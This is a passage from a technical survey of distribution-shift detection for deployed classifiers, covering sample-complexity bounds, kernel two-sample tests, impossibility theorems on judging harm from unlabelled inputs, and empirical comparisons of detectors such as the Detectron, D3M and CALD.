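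A million squares is what the engineers get if they record x1 and x2 to three decimal places. Computer scientists have worked out how many samples a test needs in such cases if it must detect every change above a given size. Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, measure the change by the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences between the probabilities of the n possible outcomes and is twice the total variation. To tell P = Q from a distance of at least ε, with a probability of at least 2/3 of being right, a test needs a number of samples of the order of

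max(n^(2/3)/ε^(4/3), n^(1/2)/ε²).

They give a test that achieves this and show that no test can do better, apart from constant factors. With n = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 215,000 samples, far fewer than the 100 million or so (n/ε²) needed to learn the distribution. *Optimal Testing of Discrete Distributions with High Probability* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues, 2020) gives a bound of the same order for total variation, so detecting every shift as large as shift B, whose total variation is 0.1, also takes roughly 215,000 samples.

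A class-based test needs far fewer inputs. By a standard result of learning theory, the number of inputs needed to estimate the probabilities of all events in a class to within ε is on the order of the VC dimension divided by ε². Convex polygons with up to five sides have VC dimension 11, so with ε = 0.1 this is about 1,100 inputs, again ignoring constants. This class is still fairly broad, since it includes the band from 0.4 to 0.5 and every region that a straight line can cut off from the square.

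But the test that needs fewer inputs also detects fewer kinds of shift. Suppose that a random half of the million squares each become 20% more likely, and the other half 20% less likely. The total variation is 0.1, yet the gains and losses inside any polygon almost cancel, so a comparison of polygons finds nothing. The change is visible only in how often deployed inputs share a square, which rises slightly. Among 1,100 deployed inputs, the expected number of pairs that share a square is less than one, with or without the shift. Among 215,000, the shift raises it from about 23,100 to about 24,000, well beyond the normal variation of about 150. Detecting patterns of this kind requires the larger sample, so an engineer who considers them implausible or harmless can do without it.

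Most deployed monitors have far more training data than new data, which reduces the number of deployed inputs they need, up to a point. For a training set of K inputs, with K no larger than n, the result of Diakonikolas and colleagues for unequal samples implies that a test needs on the order of n/(ε²√K) deployed inputs, ignoring the factor for the error probability. A million training inputs would reduce the requirement in the example from 215,000 to 100,000. More training data would not reduce it further, because the engineers would already know the source distribution well enough.

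An input-only test that tolerates small changes needs even more samples. The formula of Chan and colleagues applies to a test that may raise an alarm at any difference, however slight. If the test must also not raise an alarm when the L1 distance is small but not zero, the required number of samples, for a fixed ε, rises from order n^(2/3) to order n/log n. For a million outcomes, that is an increase from about 10,000 to about 72,000, ignoring constant factors.

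### Kernel tests in high dimensions

MMD has a reputation for coping well with high-dimensional data. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) traces this reputation partly to a confusion between estimation and testing. The error in an estimate of MMD has a bound that does not depend on the number of features, but the true value may shrink as features are added, so it can still become harder to distinguish from zero.

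Reddi and colleagues found that earlier experiments had compared test performance across dimensions unfairly. Suppose P and Q are Gaussian distributions whose means differ by 1 in every feature. Each new feature adds evidence of the shift, so a test may seem unaffected by dimension only because the problem gets easier. Reddi and colleagues call a series of alternatives fair if the KL divergence between P and Q stays constant as the number of features grows. A difference of 1 in the first feature and none in the others meets this condition.

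Against fair alternatives, the power of MMD fell with dimension at every bandwidth they tried. For Gaussian data with a standard deviation of σ in each of d features, and a Gaussian kernel written as exp(−‖x − y‖²/γ²), they derive the approximation

MMD² ≈ ‖difference in means‖² / [γ²(1 + 2σ²/γ²)^(d/2 + 1)].

The median rule sets the bandwidth γ to roughly σ√d, where d is the number of features, and MMD² then shrinks in proportion to 1/d. A bandwidth that is too small makes MMD² far smaller. With a difference in means of 1, σ = 1 and 100 features, MMD² is about 0.004 at the median rule's γ of 10, and about 5 × 10⁻²⁵ if γ is 1. The median rule was the best choice in this example, but larger bandwidths gave more power for Laplace distributions with a Laplace kernel.

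A year later, much the same team published a result more favourable to MMD. In *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs*, Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues (2015) proved that when the means differ, MMD has the same power as tests designed only to detect a difference in means, although it can also detect other changes. They call this a "free lunch". The proof assumes that P and Q have the same covariance, that no few directions dominate the variance, that the signal is not too strong, that the number of features is large relative to the sample, and that the bandwidth is well above the one chosen by the median rule. In their simulations, the result held more widely, including with the median rule. When only the covariances differed, MMD had more power than the specialised test, and its power depended on the bandwidth.

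The two papers do not conflict, because the specialised tests do not know the direction of the difference either. With n inputs on each side and a difference of Ψ standard deviations, both kinds of test have a power of approximately

Φ((nΨ²/√8 − 1.645√d) / √(d + nΨ²))

at the 5% level. If n is 50 and Ψ is 1, this is about 54% with 100 features, 14% with 1,000 and 7% with 10,000. A test aimed in the right direction would have more than 99.9% power in all three cases. Ramdas and colleagues also prove that, for features with equal variances and no correlation, no test can do better unless it knows something about the direction. The lunch is free only for someone who has already paid for not knowing it.

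Reducing computation can also reduce power. A version of MMD that uses each input only once or twice takes time proportional to n instead of n². With 1,000 features and a difference of one standard deviation, the formulas of Ramdas and colleagues imply that this version needs about 50,000 inputs on each side for 80% power, while the full version needs about 230. *A Scalable Nystrom-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (2025) presents a test that saves time by approximating the kernel and still achieves the best possible rate of detection when MMD measures the difference between P and Q.

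### Combining several kernels

Hagrass and Sriperumbudur (2026), in *Regularization vs. Convolution in Kernel-Based Hypothesis Testing*, explain that the squared MMD separates the difference between P and Q into components, from broad trends to fine detail, and takes a weighted sum of their squares. The weights fall towards zero for the finer components, so a test with a fixed kernel needs many more inputs to detect a fine difference than a broad one of the same size. The test is optimal if size is measured by MMD, which gives little weight to the same fine detail, but not if it is measured by the squared difference between the densities. Engineers can correct the imbalance by using a smaller bandwidth as the sample grows, or by adjusting the weights directly.

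Both remedies leave a setting to choose, and the right choice depends on the unknown shift. One solution is to use several kernels at once. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya (2023), in *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests*, compute the squared MMD with five bandwidths, from half to twice the median, and combine the five estimates as

T = mᵀ S⁻¹ m,

where m is the list of estimates and S is their estimated covariance matrix when P = Q. Dividing by the covariance puts the estimates on a common scale and allows for overlap between kernels that respond to the same features of the data. With 100 inputs on each side and between 5 and 150 features, the combined test had clearly more power than single-kernel tests with the median bandwidth. It even beat kernels whose bandwidth had been tuned on additional data. In a test on images of handwritten digits, a single Gaussian kernel did about as well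 when the images were clean, but the combined test kept its power at higher levels of noise.

Adding kernels to a test does not always increase its power. *DUAL* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2025) compared a test that combined 20 kernels with tests that used random subsets of five, and some of the subsets had more power. A kernel that duplicates another adds little information, and one that is insensitive to the shift adds mostly noise. In one case, the best kernel to combine with a strong one was a somewhat weaker kernel that responded to other differences, rather than the second strongest, which responded to nearly the same ones. *DUAL* therefore trains a set of kernels to be both powerful and different from each other, which requires splitting the data.

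*Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (English, Fukumizu and Suzuki, 2026) describes a newer test that avoids both training and splitting. It mixes each source input with each deployed input and adds random noise. As a setting t goes from 0 to 1, the mixture shifts from the source input to the deployed one. If P = Q, swapping the two samples makes no difference, so the mixtures at t and 1 − t have the same distribution. The test compares these two distributions at several noise levels and sets the threshold by permutation.

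English and colleagues compared it with other tests on the nine-cluster data described earlier, in which only the shapes of the clusters differ. The table shows how often each test detected the difference at the 5% level.

| Test | 90 inputs per side | 180 | 270 | 360 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD, median bandwidth | 5% | 5% | 7% | 6% |
| MMD, bandwidth chosen on half the data | 10% | 20% | 39% | 56% |
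| Classifier test (random forest) | 6% | 18% | 34% | 56% |
| MMDAgg (many bandwidths combined) | 12% | 41% | 77% | 94% |
| New test | 14% | 53% | 93% | 99.9% |

The MMD rows illustrate Janssen's point. The median bandwidth reflects the distances between clusters, but the difference lies within them, so four times as much data added almost no power. Combining bandwidths recovered nearly all the power at 360 inputs. With 90 inputs, even the best tests missed the difference most of the time.

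Theory suggests that a test loses very little power by covering many scales. If the difference between the densities has a known smoothness s (roughly, the number of derivatives it has), the smallest difference a test can reliably detect is on the order of n^(−2s/(4s + d)), where n is now the number of inputs on each side and d the number of features. English and colleagues prove that their test comes close to this rate without knowing s, provided the difference is smooth enough for the number of features. The loss is equivalent to dividing the sample size by √(log log n), which is only about 1.6 for a million inputs. Hagrass and Sriperumbudur prove a similar result for a test that combines bandwidths and weights. These results are compatible with Janssen's theorem because the smoothness assumption limits how much of the difference can consist of fine detail.

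But adaptation does not remove the effect of dimension. By the same formula, detecting a difference half as large takes 2^(2 + d/(2s)) times as many inputs. For s = 2, that is about 6 times as many with 2 features, 23 times with 10, and more than 100 million times with 100. A test aimed in the right direction needs only 4 times as many, whatever the number of features. Reducing each input to a few features before the test lowers the number of inputs needed, but it can hide the shift.

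## Whether unlabelled inputs can show that a shift is harmful

With enough data, engineers could learn the source distribution P and the deployment distribution Q exactly, and so detect any change in the inputs. They would still need to know something about the labels to tell whether the change had raised f's error.

### The change in error, input by input

Let r(x) be the expected loss of f at input x. If each input has one true label and every mistake counts as 1, r(x) is 1 where f is wrong and 0 where it is right. Writing p and q for the densities of P and Q, the change in error under covariate shift is

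error on Q − error on P = ∫ r(x) (q(x) − p(x)) dx.

The same r applies before and after the shift because neither f nor the relation between input and label has changed. Mohri's *Adaptation Theory and Algorithms* illustrates the simplest case, where the change in error equals the change in probability of the region on which f and the true rule disagree. In the toy problem, this region is the band from 0.4 to 0.5, so shift B raises the error and shift A does not.

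If engineers knew r, they could easily detect harm by averaging r(x) over the deployed inputs and comparing this one mean with the source error. The engineer with the crude monitor knew r, so about 69 unlabelled inputs were enough to detect shift B.

Concept shift adds a second term, because r itself changes from r_P to r_Q:

change in error = ∫ r_P(x) (q(x) − p(x)) dx + ∫ q(x) (r_Q(x) − r_P(x)) dx.

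Under shift C, the input distribution does not change, so the first term is zero. The second term is 20 percentage points, because f is now also wrong between 0.5 and 0.7. Unlabelled inputs contain no information about this term, so a test on them with a 5% false-alarm rate detects shift C 5% of the time.

Under covariate shift, engineers can learn r from labelled source data, but only where source inputs occur. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, who developed the CALD monitor, write the identity with the density ratio w(x) = q(x)/p(x):

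change in error = average of (w(x) − 1) × loss over source data.

This version contains only quantities that engineers can estimate from labelled source data and unlabelled deployed inputs. It requires overlap, meaning that every input that can occur in deployment can also occur in the source data. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues include this condition in their lemma but later describe the result as needing no assumptions.

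### Two worlds with identical inputs

Suppose the source data cover only the lower half of the square, and all deployed inputs come from the upper half. The predictor f still has its threshold at 0.4. In one possible world, f predicts the true label of every input in the upper half, so its error there is zero. In another, every true label there is the opposite of what f predicts, so its error is 100%. Within each world, the labelling rule never changes, so both shifts are covariate shifts.

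Engineers in the two worlds have the same predictor, the same labelled source data and the same distribution of unlabelled inputs. Any detector therefore raises an alarm with the same probability, a, in both. In the first world, a is the probability of a false alarm. In the second, 1 − a is the probability of missing a complete failure. These two error probabilities add up to 1, as they would for a detector that ignored the data and raised alarms at random. If engineers limit the probability of a false alarm to 5%, the detector's power is at most 5%. More inputs, or access to f's weights or training code, would not change this.

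Labels rarely reverse when an input crosses a line, as they do in the second world, but the argument works for any two worlds that agree on the source data. For example, the true threshold in the upper half could be 0.5 in one world and 0.7 in the other, which gives f an error of 10% or 30%. Ruling out the second world requires an assumption about the labels, which may be reasonable but doesn't come from the unlabelled inputs.

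Under covariate shift, engineers can bound the error when only some deployed inputs lie outside the region that the source data cover, and if few do, the bound can settle whether the shift is harmful. Suppose that 30% of deployed inputs lie outside that region and that f is wrong on 10% of the rest. Its overall error is then between 7% and 37%. With a source error of 10% and a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the shift could be benign or harmful. If only 4% of the inputs were outside, the error would be between 9.6% and 13.6%, and the engineers could call the shift benign whatever the missing labels were. They could also establish harm if enough inputs had moved to places where f is known to fail.

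### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) uses pairs of worlds like these to prove limits on learning. The learner receives labelled source examples and unlabelled deployed inputs, and has to produce a good predictor for Q. The paper considers three assumptions: covariate shift, a small discrepancy between P and Q, and a small joint error λ (some member of the model class does well on both P and Q). A small discrepancy and a small λ together are enough for this, as the discrepancy bound implies. If covariate shift is combined with only one of them, then for any learner and any sample sizes there is a labelling rule under which the learner has at least a 50% chance of an error of 50% or more.

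A small discrepancy is not enough to show that a shift is harmless. Suppose 2,000 points lie along a line, with source inputs spread evenly over the odd-numbered points and deployed inputs spread evenly over the even-numbered ones. The probability of any interval differs by at most 0.001 between the two, so the discrepancy for threshold rules is also at most 0.001. Every source label is 0, but the deployed labels could all be 0 or all be 1. The covariate shift assumption holds in either case, because no point occurs in both samples. A test based on the discrepancy would accept the deployed inputs in both cases, even though any predictor's error rates in the two cases add up to 100%.

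A small λ is not enough either. Suppose source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.97 and 0.99 and label 1 elsewhere. The model class contains the rules "predict 1 below t". Deployed inputs all lie above 0.99, at points that never occur in the source data. The rule that always predicts 1 has a source error of 2%, and the rule that predicts 1 only below 0.97 has a source error of 1%. They disagree on every deployed input. Whichever rule is right on those inputs, λ is at most 2%. A disagreement test would raise an alarm in both cases, although in one of them the deployed predictor makes no mistakes.

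If the points above 0.99 do occur in the source data, with label 1, engineers can reweight the source examples to resemble the deployed inputs. The second rule's estimated deployment error is then 100%, which is correct under covariate shift. But if the labels of these inputs have changed to 0, the rule's true error is 0%. Ben-David and colleagues use a similar pair of examples to show that reweighting the training data can make a learner succeed in one case and make it fail in the other, even though the unlabelled inputs are the same in both.

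The theorems are about learners, but the argument also applies to detectors because it depends only on the two worlds producing the same data. It also allows some overlap between the odd and even points. Ben-David and colleagues note that giving every missing point a tiny probability would not change the results. For instance, if the source distribution gives the deployed region a total probability of one in a million, a training set of 10,000 examples has a 99% chance of containing nothing from that region.

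### One set of inputs, two kinds of shift

Even with complete overlap, engineers cannot tell from unlabelled inputs whether a shift is harmful if they do not know what kind of shift has occurred. Garg and colleagues show this with a mixture of two bell curves, but the earlier screening example is simpler. Suppose the model's only input is one test result and it flags every positive. In the source data, 10% of patients are ill, and the test is positive for 90% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones. In deployment, the share of positives rises from 27% to 41%.

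If the test measures a symptom, the likely explanation is label shift: more patients are ill, but illness produces the same results as before. As calculated earlier, 30% of patients are then ill and the model's error falls from 19% to 17%. If the test measures a cause, such as exposure to a chemical, the likely explanation is covariate shift: more people have been exposed, but the risk at each result is unchanged. A third of positives and about 1.4% of negatives are then ill, so the error is

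0.41 × 2/3 + 0.59 × 0.014 ≈ 28%.

With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the same change in the inputs is benign under one explanation and harmful under the other. The engineers in this example know P and Q completely, so the information they lack is about causes.

Garg and colleagues prove a general version. If f can be any classifier, engineers can determine its deployment accuracy only if their assumptions, the source data and the deployed inputs are consistent with only one relation between input and label. If two relations were possible, some classifier would have a different accuracy under each. A method that could measure every classifier's accuracy without labels could also find the best classifier for Q. So no single method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift.

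### Assumptions that connect the inputs to harm

Several assumptions narrow the possible worlds enough for unlabelled inputs to say something about f's error.

| Assumption | What engineers can then infer | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift with overlap | The deployment error, by reweighting f's errors on source data | The labelling rule changes, or source data are too sparse where deployed inputs fall |
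| The true rule is in the model class and has not changed | An upper limit on the error: the largest disagreement between f and any class member that fits the source labels | The rule is outside the class, or the class is so rich that the limit is useless |
| Small joint error λ | An upper limit on the error: source error + discrepancy + λ | λ depends on the deployment labels and may be large |
| Label shift with an invertible confusion matrix | The new label proportions, and from them the new error | The inputs typical of a label change |
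| Confidence that stays calibrated in deployment | The error, from f's average confidence | f becomes confidently wrong |

Overlap can hold and still be of little use if few source examples fall where deployed inputs are common. Suppose one corner of the input space holds 1% of source inputs and half of the deployed ones. Among 1,000 labelled source examples, about 10 come from the corner, and they get half the weight in the error estimate. If f is wrong on 20% of the inputs there, the estimate has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, which is more than the tolerance in the earlier examples.

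When there are many possible inputs, source labels are scarce across the whole space. In the earlier example with a million cells, a training set of 10,000 labelled examples leaves about 99% of deployed inputs in cells with no source label, even though the overlap is perfect. In a related result, Ben-David and Urner prove in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the total number of examples a learner needs grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions about how P and Q are related and with the true rule in a small class. They also found settings in which most of these examples can be unlabelled deployed inputs, which are much easier to collect.

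Engineers therefore have to assume that what they learn about one input also applies to similar ones. Choosing a model class is one way to make this assumption, and the class determines which inputs count as similar. This limits how independent of model classes a detector of *harmful* shifts can be. A test that only detects changes in the inputs can avoid the predictor's class because it isn't used to draw conclusions about errors. Drawing such conclusions without labels requires an assumption about the labels.

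Assuming that the true rule belongs to the class greatly narrows the possibilities when the class is small. If the true rule is a threshold on x1, engineers can learn from source data in the lower half of the square that the threshold is 0.5. They then know that f errs only between 0.4 and 0.5 in the upper half too, and can calculate its error there without labels. But source data can support the assumption only in the lower half. A larger class is more likely to contain the true rule but also leaves more of the new predictions undetermined, as the example with quadratic boundaries showed. If a network can fit both of the worlds described earlier, assuming that it can represent the true rule does not rule out either world.

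The joint error is harder to assess, and features from a neural network can make a shift look less harmful than it is. Suppose source inputs lie between 0 and 1, with label 1 above 0.5, but deployed inputs lie between 2 and 3, with label 1 below 2.5. A feature extractor that keeps only the digits after the decimal point makes the two samples look the same. Every test on the features then accepts the deployed inputs, but a predictor trained on these features that is perfect on the source data is wrong on every deployed input.

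*On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives a counterexample of this kind, in which matched features and a low source error are not enough because the features typical of each class have changed. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) analyses the error that arises when an extractor discards information, and describes that error as unobservable. Overlap between features is therefore weaker evidence than overlap between inputs.

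Unlabelled inputs can at least partly test whether label shift holds. If it holds in the screening example, the share of positives must lie between 20%, the rate among healthy patients, and 90%, the rate among ill patients. A share of 95% would rule out label shift, but 41% is consistent with it and, as shown above, with covariate shift. More detailed inputs allow stricter checks, which can show that the inputs do not fit the assumption but cannot confirm the labels.

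Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues added a second signal to CALD that relies on the model being calibrated. The combined monitor raises an alarm only if CALD's own test does and the model's confidence has fallen. On benign shifts, the average rate of correct silence rose from 50% to 83%, while the detection rate on harmful shifts fell only from 80% to 77%. This suggests that confidence often carries information about harm. However, on data from a bank's marketing calls, confidence fell sharply although accuracy had fallen by only about 4 percentage points, and the second signal removed none of the false alarms. With an overconfident model, the second signal would instead suppress true alarms.

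### Injected concept shifts

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues also ran a controlled test of CALD, which tries to make the model contradict itself on each new batch. They created two kinds of shift in each of ten datasets. For concept shift, they swapped the class labels of the deployed batch and left the inputs unchanged. For label shift, they changed the proportions of the classes but kept the inputs typical of each class.

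The detection scores are AUROC values. AUROC is the probability that the monitor ranks a shifted batch as more suspicious than an unshifted one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The table shows results for five of the ten datasets.

| Dataset | AUROC, no shift | AUROC, label shift | AUROC, concept shift | Fall in accuracy under concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 65 points |
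| Waterbirds | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 98 points |
| Bank Marketing | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 83 points |
| Covertype | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 87 points |
| UCI Heart | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 52 points |

The concept shifts reduced accuracy by between 52 and 98 percentage points, yet on nine of the ten datasets the AUROC stayed within 0.03 of its value without a shift. The exception was Covertype, where the sampling procedure had slightly altered the inputs, and Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues attribute the detection to that side effect. CALD detected label shift strongly on seven datasets, although these shifts barely changed the accuracy. It missed label shift on two datasets where the inputs of different classes overlap heavily, so that changing the proportions hardly moved the inputs. (UCI Heart is difficult to interpret because its AUROC was already high without a shift.)

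The experiment used only two random seeds, but the result for concept shift hardly depends on the number of runs, because any monitor that uses only inputs must behave as before if their distribution is unchanged. The experiment is mainly useful for checking whether anything else leaked through, as happened on Covertype. Concept shifts in practice may be easier to detect, because the inputs often change at the same time. For example, a new variant of a disease might bring new symptoms. An alarm would then be a response to the symptoms, and its strength would be a poor guide to the number of wrong diagnoses.

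### What an alarm about harm can claim

Only methods that use deployment labels can support a claim about risk without assuming a particular kind of shift. The sequential tests of Podkopaev and Ramdas are such methods, as is the version that adds synthetic labels.

Some label-free methods also support conclusions about risk, but only under certain assumptions. Black box shift detection assumes label shift, and confidence thresholds assume a stable relation between confidence and accuracy. The error estimators of Amoukou and colleagues are meant to approximate r using source data, so their results depend on how well r carries over to the new inputs. These methods can be accurate in practice, but unlabelled data cannot show when they have become inaccurate.

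In the testable learning of Chandrasekaran and colleagues, the learner guarantees something about risk, conditional on λ, only when it accepts. A rejection is based on the inputs alone and doesn't show that the risk is high.

The Detectron's alarms are best read as indicating undetermined predictions. Ginsberg and colleagues call a shift harmful if f "can no longer be assumed to generalize", which is a weaker condition than an increase in f's error. The same reading fits D3M's alarms about "deteriorating" shifts. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues state that CALD's main signal detects a difference between distributions, not harm.

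A low disagreement rate can support a stronger claim than a high one. If the true rule is unchanged and is one of the equally good models, f's error cannot exceed its largest disagreement with any of them. Under this assumption, if the largest disagreement on a new batch were 3%, f would be wrong on at most 3% of the batch. If it were 60%, the error could be anywhere from zero to 60%, and engineers would need labels to narrow the range.

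## What experiments comparing the detectors found

Theory shows which changes a detector can find with enough data, but not how often it will find the shifts that engineers meet in practice. To measure that, researchers run several detectors on the same shifted batches, usually testing at the 5% level, and report the detection rate, which is the share of shifted batches that trigger an alarm. A high rate is good if the shift is harmful, but a detector meant to flag only harmful shifts should stay near 5% on benign ones.

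### Ten kinds of simulated shift

Rabanser and colleagues compared detectors on images from CIFAR-10 and from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They created ten kinds of shift. Some added noise, and others rotated, moved and enlarged the images, removed images of one class, or combined these changes. One kind was adversarial and made small changes meant to mislead a classifier. They varied the share of affected images from 10% to 100% and repeated each test on five random splits of the data. The table shows the share of shifts detected at the 5% level, averaged over all ten kinds.

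| Test | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) on class probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Chi-squared on predicted labels | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| KS on raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| KS on 32 principal components | 11% | 36% | 54% | 63% |
| Classifier two-sample test | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| MMD on raw pixels | 14% | 28% | 55% | not run |
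| MMD on features from an untrained autoencoder | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |

Among the tests that examine one variable at a time, those using the predictor's class probabilities did best at every sample size. Tests using only the predicted labels did much worse, so most of the useful information was in the predictor's confidence.

The result does not show that comparing outputs is always better than comparing inputs. The statistic mattered too, since MMD on the same class probabilities detected only 50% of shifts with 1,000 images, 20 points fewer than the KS tests. The class probabilities also had the advantage that there are only ten of them, so the Bonferroni correction is milder than for 32 components or thousands of pixels. Another advantage was that adversarial alterations target a classifier's outputs. With 1,000 images, the KS tests on class probabilities detected 83% of the adversarial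 shifts, while MMD on the autoencoder features detected 40%. MMD on the autoencoder features did better on heavy noise in small batches, detecting 50% of those shifts with ten images, compared with 17% for the KS tests on class probabilities.

The averages also combine shifts with very different detection rates. Removing images of one class is a pure label shift, the case covered by the proof for black box shift detection. Yet the KS tests on class probabilities detected only 40% of these shifts with 1,000 images and 70% with 10,000. These shifts were small, since removing a tenth of one class out of ten lowers that class's share by less than one percentage point, and removing the whole class gives a total variation of only 0.1. The weakest noise was detected only 10% of the time, even with 10,000 images.

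### Small batches and harmful shifts

Ginsberg and colleagues wanted to detect shift from far fewer inputs. They tested the Detectron, which trains rival models to disagree with the predictor, on batches of 10, 20 and 50 inputs from three real shifts. The first was from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, where their network's accuracy fell from 87% to 77%. The second used Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images labelled for cancer. The training images came from three hospitals and the new ones from another, and accuracy fell from 93% to 81%. The third used heart-disease records, with training patients from Cleveland and Hungary and new patients from Switzerland and Long Beach, California.

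They drew 100 random batches of each size. The table shows detection rates at the 5% level for the smallest and largest batches.

| Test | CIFAR-10.1: 10 | 50 | Tissue: 10 | 50 | Heart: 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS on class probabilities | 7% | 12% | 16% | 87% | 13% | 46% |
| Classifier two-sample test | 3% | 4% | 11% | 59% | 15% | 98% |
| MMD with a learned kernel | 24% | 5% | 42% | 69% | 9% | 27% |
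| H-divergence | 2% | 4% | 3% | 23% | 15% | 37% |
| Ordinary ensemble, entropy | 33% | 68% | 14% | 82% | 13% | 64% |
| Detectron, disagreement rate | 37% | 83% | 97% | 96% | 24% | 82% |
| Detectron, entropy | 35% | 92% | 97% | 100% | 45% | 100% |

The entropy version of the Detectron detected 92% of CIFAR-10.1 batches of 50, while most general tests did little better than their false-alarm rate. Ginsberg and colleagues also tried Projection Norm, which estimates a model's error without labels. It detected 39% of batches of 50 and needed about 500 images to reach 99%.

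The learned kernel baseline gave a suspicious result: it detected 24% of CIFAR-10.1 batches of 10 but only 5% of batches of 50, although more data should make a shift easier to find. Ginsberg and colleagues note that earlier studies had validated this test and the H-divergence only on samples of at least 200. The kernel test's results here are poor evidence of how well such a test could do with settings suited to small batches.

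Errors alone cannot explain the Detectron's high detection rates. Suppose engineers had the true labels for ten of the new tissue images and knew that the source error rate was 7%. To keep false alarms below 5%, they would have to see at least three mistakes before raising an alarm. At the new error rate of 19%, a batch of ten contains that many only about 29% of the time. The Detectron raised an alarm on 97% of such batches without any labels, so it must have responded to something easier to detect than the mistakes, perhaps the noticeably higher contrast of the new hospital's images. Responding to such a change speeds up detection, but all three shifts in the comparison were harmful, so the experiment cannot show whether a harmless change in contrast would also have set off the alarm.

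### Why the output-based test won one comparison and lost the other

KS tests on class probabilities ranked first in one study but detected only 12% of CIFAR-10.1 batches in the other. Most of this conflict disappears when shifts of similar strength are compared. Rabanser and colleagues also grouped their results by the size of the shift. With 50 images, the test detected 14% of small shifts, 39% of medium ones and 78% of large ones. The 12% detection rate on CIFAR-10.1, a subtle shift, is close to the rate for small shifts. The 87% rate on the tissue images, which have an obvious change in contrast, is closer to the rate for large ones.

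The rest of the conflict arises because the studies compared different detectors. Rabanser and colleagues did not include a disagreement test, so the class probabilities only had to outperform methods that were also weak on small batches.

The classifier two-sample test was weak for a different reason. It has to use half of its data for training. In a batch of 50, a large image network has only 25 deployed images from which to learn what has changed, and the other 25 are used to test it. Detection rates were low in both studies, at 11% for the simulated shifts and 4% for CIFAR-10.1. With 10,000 images, the rate for the simulated shifts rose to 67%. On the heart-disease records, the same procedure detected the shift in 98% of batches of 50. Those records have only nine features, and the classifier was a set of boosted decision trees, which can learn from a few dozen patients.

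### How much disagreement adds

The heart-disease comparison also mixes two kinds of predictor. Ginsberg and colleagues used boosted trees for the Detectron and the classifier test, and small neural networks for all the other methods. With 50 patients, the entropy Detectron and the classifier test were the top two methods, so some of their lead may come from the boosted trees.

The shift also harmed the two predictors unequally. Ginsberg and colleagues measured performance by the probability that the model ranks a random ill patient above a random healthy one, where 50% is chance. This probability fell from 88% to 70% for the trees and from 85% to 42% for the neural network. The output-based test was therefore applied to the more badly damaged model, yet it detected the shift less often. A fair comparison would have run all the methods on both predictors.

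The ordinary ensemble, a more informative baseline, consists of several networks trained in the usual way from different random starting points, without being trained to disagree. On CIFAR-10.1 it detected 33% of batches of 10 and 52% of batches of 20, while the better version of the Detectron detected 37% and 56%. The standard errors are about 5 percentage points, so these differences could be due to chance. Specially trained detectors showed a clear advantage only with batches of 50 and on the tissue images, where the ensemble detected 14% of batches of 10. An engineer who already runs an ensemble might try it as a monitor first, since it needs no further training for each batch.

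The corrected disagreement loss that Marchant and colleagues proposed could widen the Detectron's lead on CIFAR-10.1, which has ten classes. The competing detectors may also have been weaker than they should have been on that dataset. The correction would make no difference on the tissue and heart-disease tasks, which have only two classes.

### D3M against published baselines

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M, which samples possible labels instead of training rival models, on the same three shifts. They report these detection rates, with standard deviations over ten separately trained monitors.

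| Shift | 10 inputs | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 40% ± 10 | 45% ± 10 | 74% ± 12 | 91% ± 11 | 99% ± 1 |
| Tissue images | 89% ± 20 | 93% ± 5 | 99% ± 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Heart disease | 38% ± 19 | 25% ± 28 | 69% ± 33 | 93% ± 10 | 99% ± 1 |

With 50 heart patients, a standard deviation of 33 points means some of the ten monitors detected nearly every batch while others missed most of them. A hospital would train only one monitor and could not tell from these averages which kind it had. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the noise to the sampling.

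Nguyen and colleagues' comparison of D3M with other methods appears to mix significance levels. Every baseline figure matches the one that Ginsberg and colleagues had published for a 5% level, down to the margins of error. Nguyen and colleagues state a level of 10% for all their experiments (though their charts for hospital data give 5%), and they kept only the runs of D3M whose false-alarm rate stayed below 10%. A higher level makes detection easier. The disagreement version of the Detectron had a detection rate of 24% on ten heart patients and 37% on ten CIFAR-10.1 images, compared with 38% and 40% for D3M. If the Detectron's test statistic were normally distributed, its rates would rise to about 37% and 51% at the 10% level, so D3M's apparent lead would vanish in the first case and reverse in the second.

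The comparison also omits the stronger, entropy version of the Detectron, which detected the shift in every batch of 50 heart patients. However, the reported margins put D3M at a disadvantage, because its margins include variation from retraining, while the baselines' margins cover only the variation among batches for a predictor trained once. The baselines might look less stable too if someone retrained them ten times.

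Based on these figures, working without the training data seems to make D3M's detection rate somewhat lower and much less predictable in small batches. This disadvantage almost disappears in batches of 200 inputs.

### Benign shifts

If a comparison includes only harmful shifts, a detector that reacts to every change will score well. Rabanser and colleagues had already found that detectors can raise alarms about harmless changes. They trained a classifier on photographs of 100 objects taken from angles in one half of a full rotation, and tested it on photographs from the other half. Their tests detected the change, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. The tests also detected a shift between the official training and test sets of MNIST, which are supposed to come from the same distribution. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right, a statistically clear difference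 that had no practical effect on the classifier.

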